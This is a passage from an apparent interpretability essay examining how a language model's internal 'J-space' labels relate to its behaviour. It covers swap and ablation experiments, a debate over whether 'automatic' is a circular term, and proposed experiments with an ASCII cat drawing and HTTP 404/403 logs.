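As with the character count, the grammatical labels "adjective" and "past" appeared in readouts only when a question asked for those properties. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared at several positions when the question asked for it, and at few or none when the model only had to predict a word. The model still predicted correctly, for example writing "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

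The model can therefore use a property without forming a label for it. By contrast, the instruction to imagine that JavaScript code was Python put "python" in the readout but changed the output of the probe for the code's actual language only a little.

These measurements show that the label and the property can differ, but not which one the model uses for its next step. Researchers could test this by telling a model to imagine Python while it reads JavaScript, then asking it to name the language in one run and continue the code in another. If the tasks divide as they did for Spanish, the model should say "Python" in the first run and write JavaScript in the second. But the instruction to imagine Python might itself lead the model to write Python. A swap would avoid this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

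### Removing many labels at once

A swap changes one label in one kind of task, so the same researchers also removed most of what the J-lens could read and measured Sonnet 4.5's performance on fourteen tasks. At each token, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each one. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in a run without the ablation, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

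| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even with the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |

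The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The ablation reduced the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps record intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

The ablation changed the predicted next word in ordinary text much less often than it disrupted multi-step questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model's continuations were still plausible but more generic.

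The results broadly agree with the swaps, since classification and extraction were unaffected while multi-step reasoning was impaired. But the tasks also differ in how the model answers. In several of the unaffected tasks, it chooses between given answers or copies a phrase from the passage, whereas most of the impaired tasks require it to compose an answer. For example, the multiple-choice and trivia questions both depend heavily on recalling facts, but only the trivia scores fell sharply.

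The ablation itself may contribute to this difference. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which the model writes immediately, but may not protect an answer that comes several words later or the rhyme at the end of a sonnet line. Testing the same trivia questions with and without answer options would show how much the format matters.

The answer format also matters for drawings, because *ASCIIEval* is a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. A model might keep its score there after the ablation but lose the ability to describe the same drawings in free text. If so, a correct choice would be poor evidence that the model had used an internal label.

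### Whether "automatic" is a circular term

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on the J-space automatic, and suggest that this independence could define automaticity in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true but uninformative, because a task found to need it would no longer count as automatic.

The experiments themselves are not circular, because researchers can observe that the same swap changes "Hola" to "Bonjour" in one task and leaves the continuation in Spanish in the other, whatever they call the two tasks. They also chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear in advance, so the results could have proved them wrong.

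The circularity matters once someone uses the term to explain or predict a result. The researchers propose that a model needs the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to an operation specified in the prompt. This explanation fits finding the capital of a country or the first letter of a number, but it fits detecting a foreign sentence less well, since the prompt also specifies that question and the answer is an explicit yes or no. If the swap had changed that answer, one could just as easily have called the task flexible. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

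In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the findings with the human division between conscious and automatic processing. They helped develop the workspace theory that the J-space research draws on. One of their examples is a visual illusion that changes what people report seeing but not necessarily how they move their hands. Similarly, in the line-width experiment, the swap changed the number in the model's answer but not where the model broke the line.

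But what is automatic for people only partly matches the model's behaviour, as Gurnee and colleagues note. People would probably say that finding the odd one out and completing an analogy both take some thought, but the ablation impaired only the analogies. A better standard would come from the model and would not depend on J-lens interventions.

How often a model practises a task in training may help explain whether the task uses the label. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* cites work by Michaud and colleagues that sorted the skills of a small model, with 70 million parameters, into clusters. Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 clusters. A model practises this on every wrapped email and court ruling in its training data, but very few documents require it to produce the first letter of a character count. On this basis, one could have predicted before any swap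 that line wrapping would be automatic.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether holding one thing in mind interferes with another in a model, as it does in people. In a later experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a sentence while concentrating on a concept and solving a sum. The answer to the sum reached the top five words of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had no concept to hold in mind. When either the concept or the sum was in the readout at a given token, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control.

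Researchers could therefore give a model a sum to work out silently while it wraps text or finds the first letter of a character count. If the sum interfered with finding the first letter but not with placing line breaks, calling line breaking "automatic" would mean more than that a swap doesn't affect it. Testing many tasks this way would show whether interference generally predicts the effect of a swap.

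### A drawn cat with the label of a dog

The same design would suit an ASCII drawing. The following is a proposed experiment, with predictions but no results. It starts with the upper half of a cat's face:

```
   /\     /\
  /  \___/  \
 |   o   o   |
```

Researchers would first check that the model recognises the animal from these rows and that "cat" appears in the readout. They would then replace "cat" with "dog" and ask the model to name the animal, give its sound or finish the drawing. The question should come after the drawing, so that the drawing produces the same activations in every task.

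A fourth task would be to identify the row that doesn't belong in the complete face. The misplaced row should come from a drawing of a dog, perhaps one with a hanging tongue, so that it is out of place only if the model treats the drawing as a cat. Moving the mouth above the eyes would be a poor test because that is wrong for a dog too. Swapping two labels might leave both present, as with the French sentence, so the researchers should replace "cat" and remove any separate trace of "dog" that the tongue produces.

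| Task after the swap | If the model uses the label for every task | If it uses the label only for flexible tasks | If the label is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | Dog | Dog | Cat |
| Give its sound | Woof | Woof | Meow |
| Finish the drawing | A dog's muzzle | A cat's whiskers | A cat's whiskers |
| Find the row that doesn't belong | A row typical of a cat | The dog's row | The dog's row |

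Naming the animal is the least informative of these tasks, because steering the model strongly enough towards "dog" might make it produce that word whether or not it normally uses its label. Asking for the animal's sound is a better test because the model has to infer the sound from the animal.

The "only for flexible tasks" column is least certain for the drawing. Finishing a drawing counts as automatic in that column, like continuing a Spanish passage, but models draw faces in punctuation much less often than they write Spanish, so they may depend more on having identified the subject. Tarng and colleagues put whiskers on a smiley by steering towards "say cat", whereas the swap would test whether the model relies on a label it formed itself. People who don't know which drawings come from the altered runs should judge whether each looks more like a cat or a dog.

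Swaps of animal names may also fail for technical reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. At normal strength, the swap produced the intended answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but rarely with animals and never with number words. Doubling the strength raised the number of successes across all four categories from 76 to 101 of 192. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Therefore, unless the same swap at the same strength turned "meow" into "woof", an unchanged drawing would not be evidence that the model draws without using the label.

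The researchers may also need to swap more than one word. If the readout contains "kitten" and "feline" as well as "cat", swapping only "cat" could leave the original answer unchanged. They could swap the whole group, as in the Chinese antonym experiment, replacing "kitten", "feline" and "cat" with "puppy", "canine" and "dog".

Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Scrambled characters.** Shuffling the characters within each row preserves the row lengths and the punctuation but destroys the face. "Cat" should disappear from the readout. If the model still answers "meow" before any swap, it may be guessing a common animal, and its answer to the original drawing is weak evidence that it recognised the cat.
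- **An unrelated swap of equal size.** Exchanging "chair" and "table" should leave the answers alone. Neither word is likely to be active, however, so an ordinary swap would barely change the activation. The researchers would have to scale it up until it moved the activation as far as the swap of "cat" and "dog" does.
- **Clamping.** Later layers might recognise the cat again from the drawing and restore the original label. To prevent this, researchers could hold the amounts of "cat" and "dog" at their swapped values in every later workspace layer. If the model still drew whiskers, a restored label could not be the reason.

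Clamping could also show whether information outside the J-space works through the label. Researchers could swap the part of the cat representation that the J-lens cannot read, while holding the "cat" and "dog" labels at their normal values. On multi-step text questions, a similar swap changed 28% of answers, but only 6% with the labels clamped, so most of its effect came through the J-space. For a drawing, the result might differ by task. The swap might change the animal's sound only through the label, but still change its whiskers with the label clamped. That would be good evidence that the model produces the whiskers from a representation of the cat that has no name.

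### The same test for 404 and 403

An error code can test the same distinction more cleanly, because its meaning is exact. This design is also a proposal. In the following log, 404 (not found) and 403 (access refused) each go with an error page of a particular size in bytes:

```
"GET /a7 HTTP/1.1" 404 196
"GET /k2 HTTP/1.1" 403 199
"GET /p9 HTTP/1.1" 404 196
"GET /m4 HTTP/1.1" 404
```

The next number should be 196. A model can infer this from the pattern without knowing what 404 means, so to continue the log it has to tell the codes apart but not interpret them. It does need the meaning to answer other questions, such as what went wrong with the last request or what the visitor should do next. The researchers could also ask which line differs from the others in a log with one 403 among many 404s.

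If the readout contained "missing" at a 404 and "forbidden" at a 403, the researchers could swap those words. Swapping the numerals would be less useful because it would change the code as well as its meaning. After the words are swapped, a model that uses the label only for flexible tasks should write that the server refused access and that the visitor should log in, but it should still write 196 and pick out the 403. If the label affected every task, the model might write 199 instead. If the label were a by-product, the model would still write that the page was missing.

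The controls would be much the same, with an unassigned code such as 474 in place of the scrambled drawing. Researchers would also need to read the activations before and after the question. If "missing" appears as soon as the model processes the code, the label resembles "Spanish", which was present whatever the task. If it appears only after someone asks what went wrong, it resembles the character count, and a search for labels in server logs with no question attached would find nothing, even though the model can identify the code's meaning when asked.
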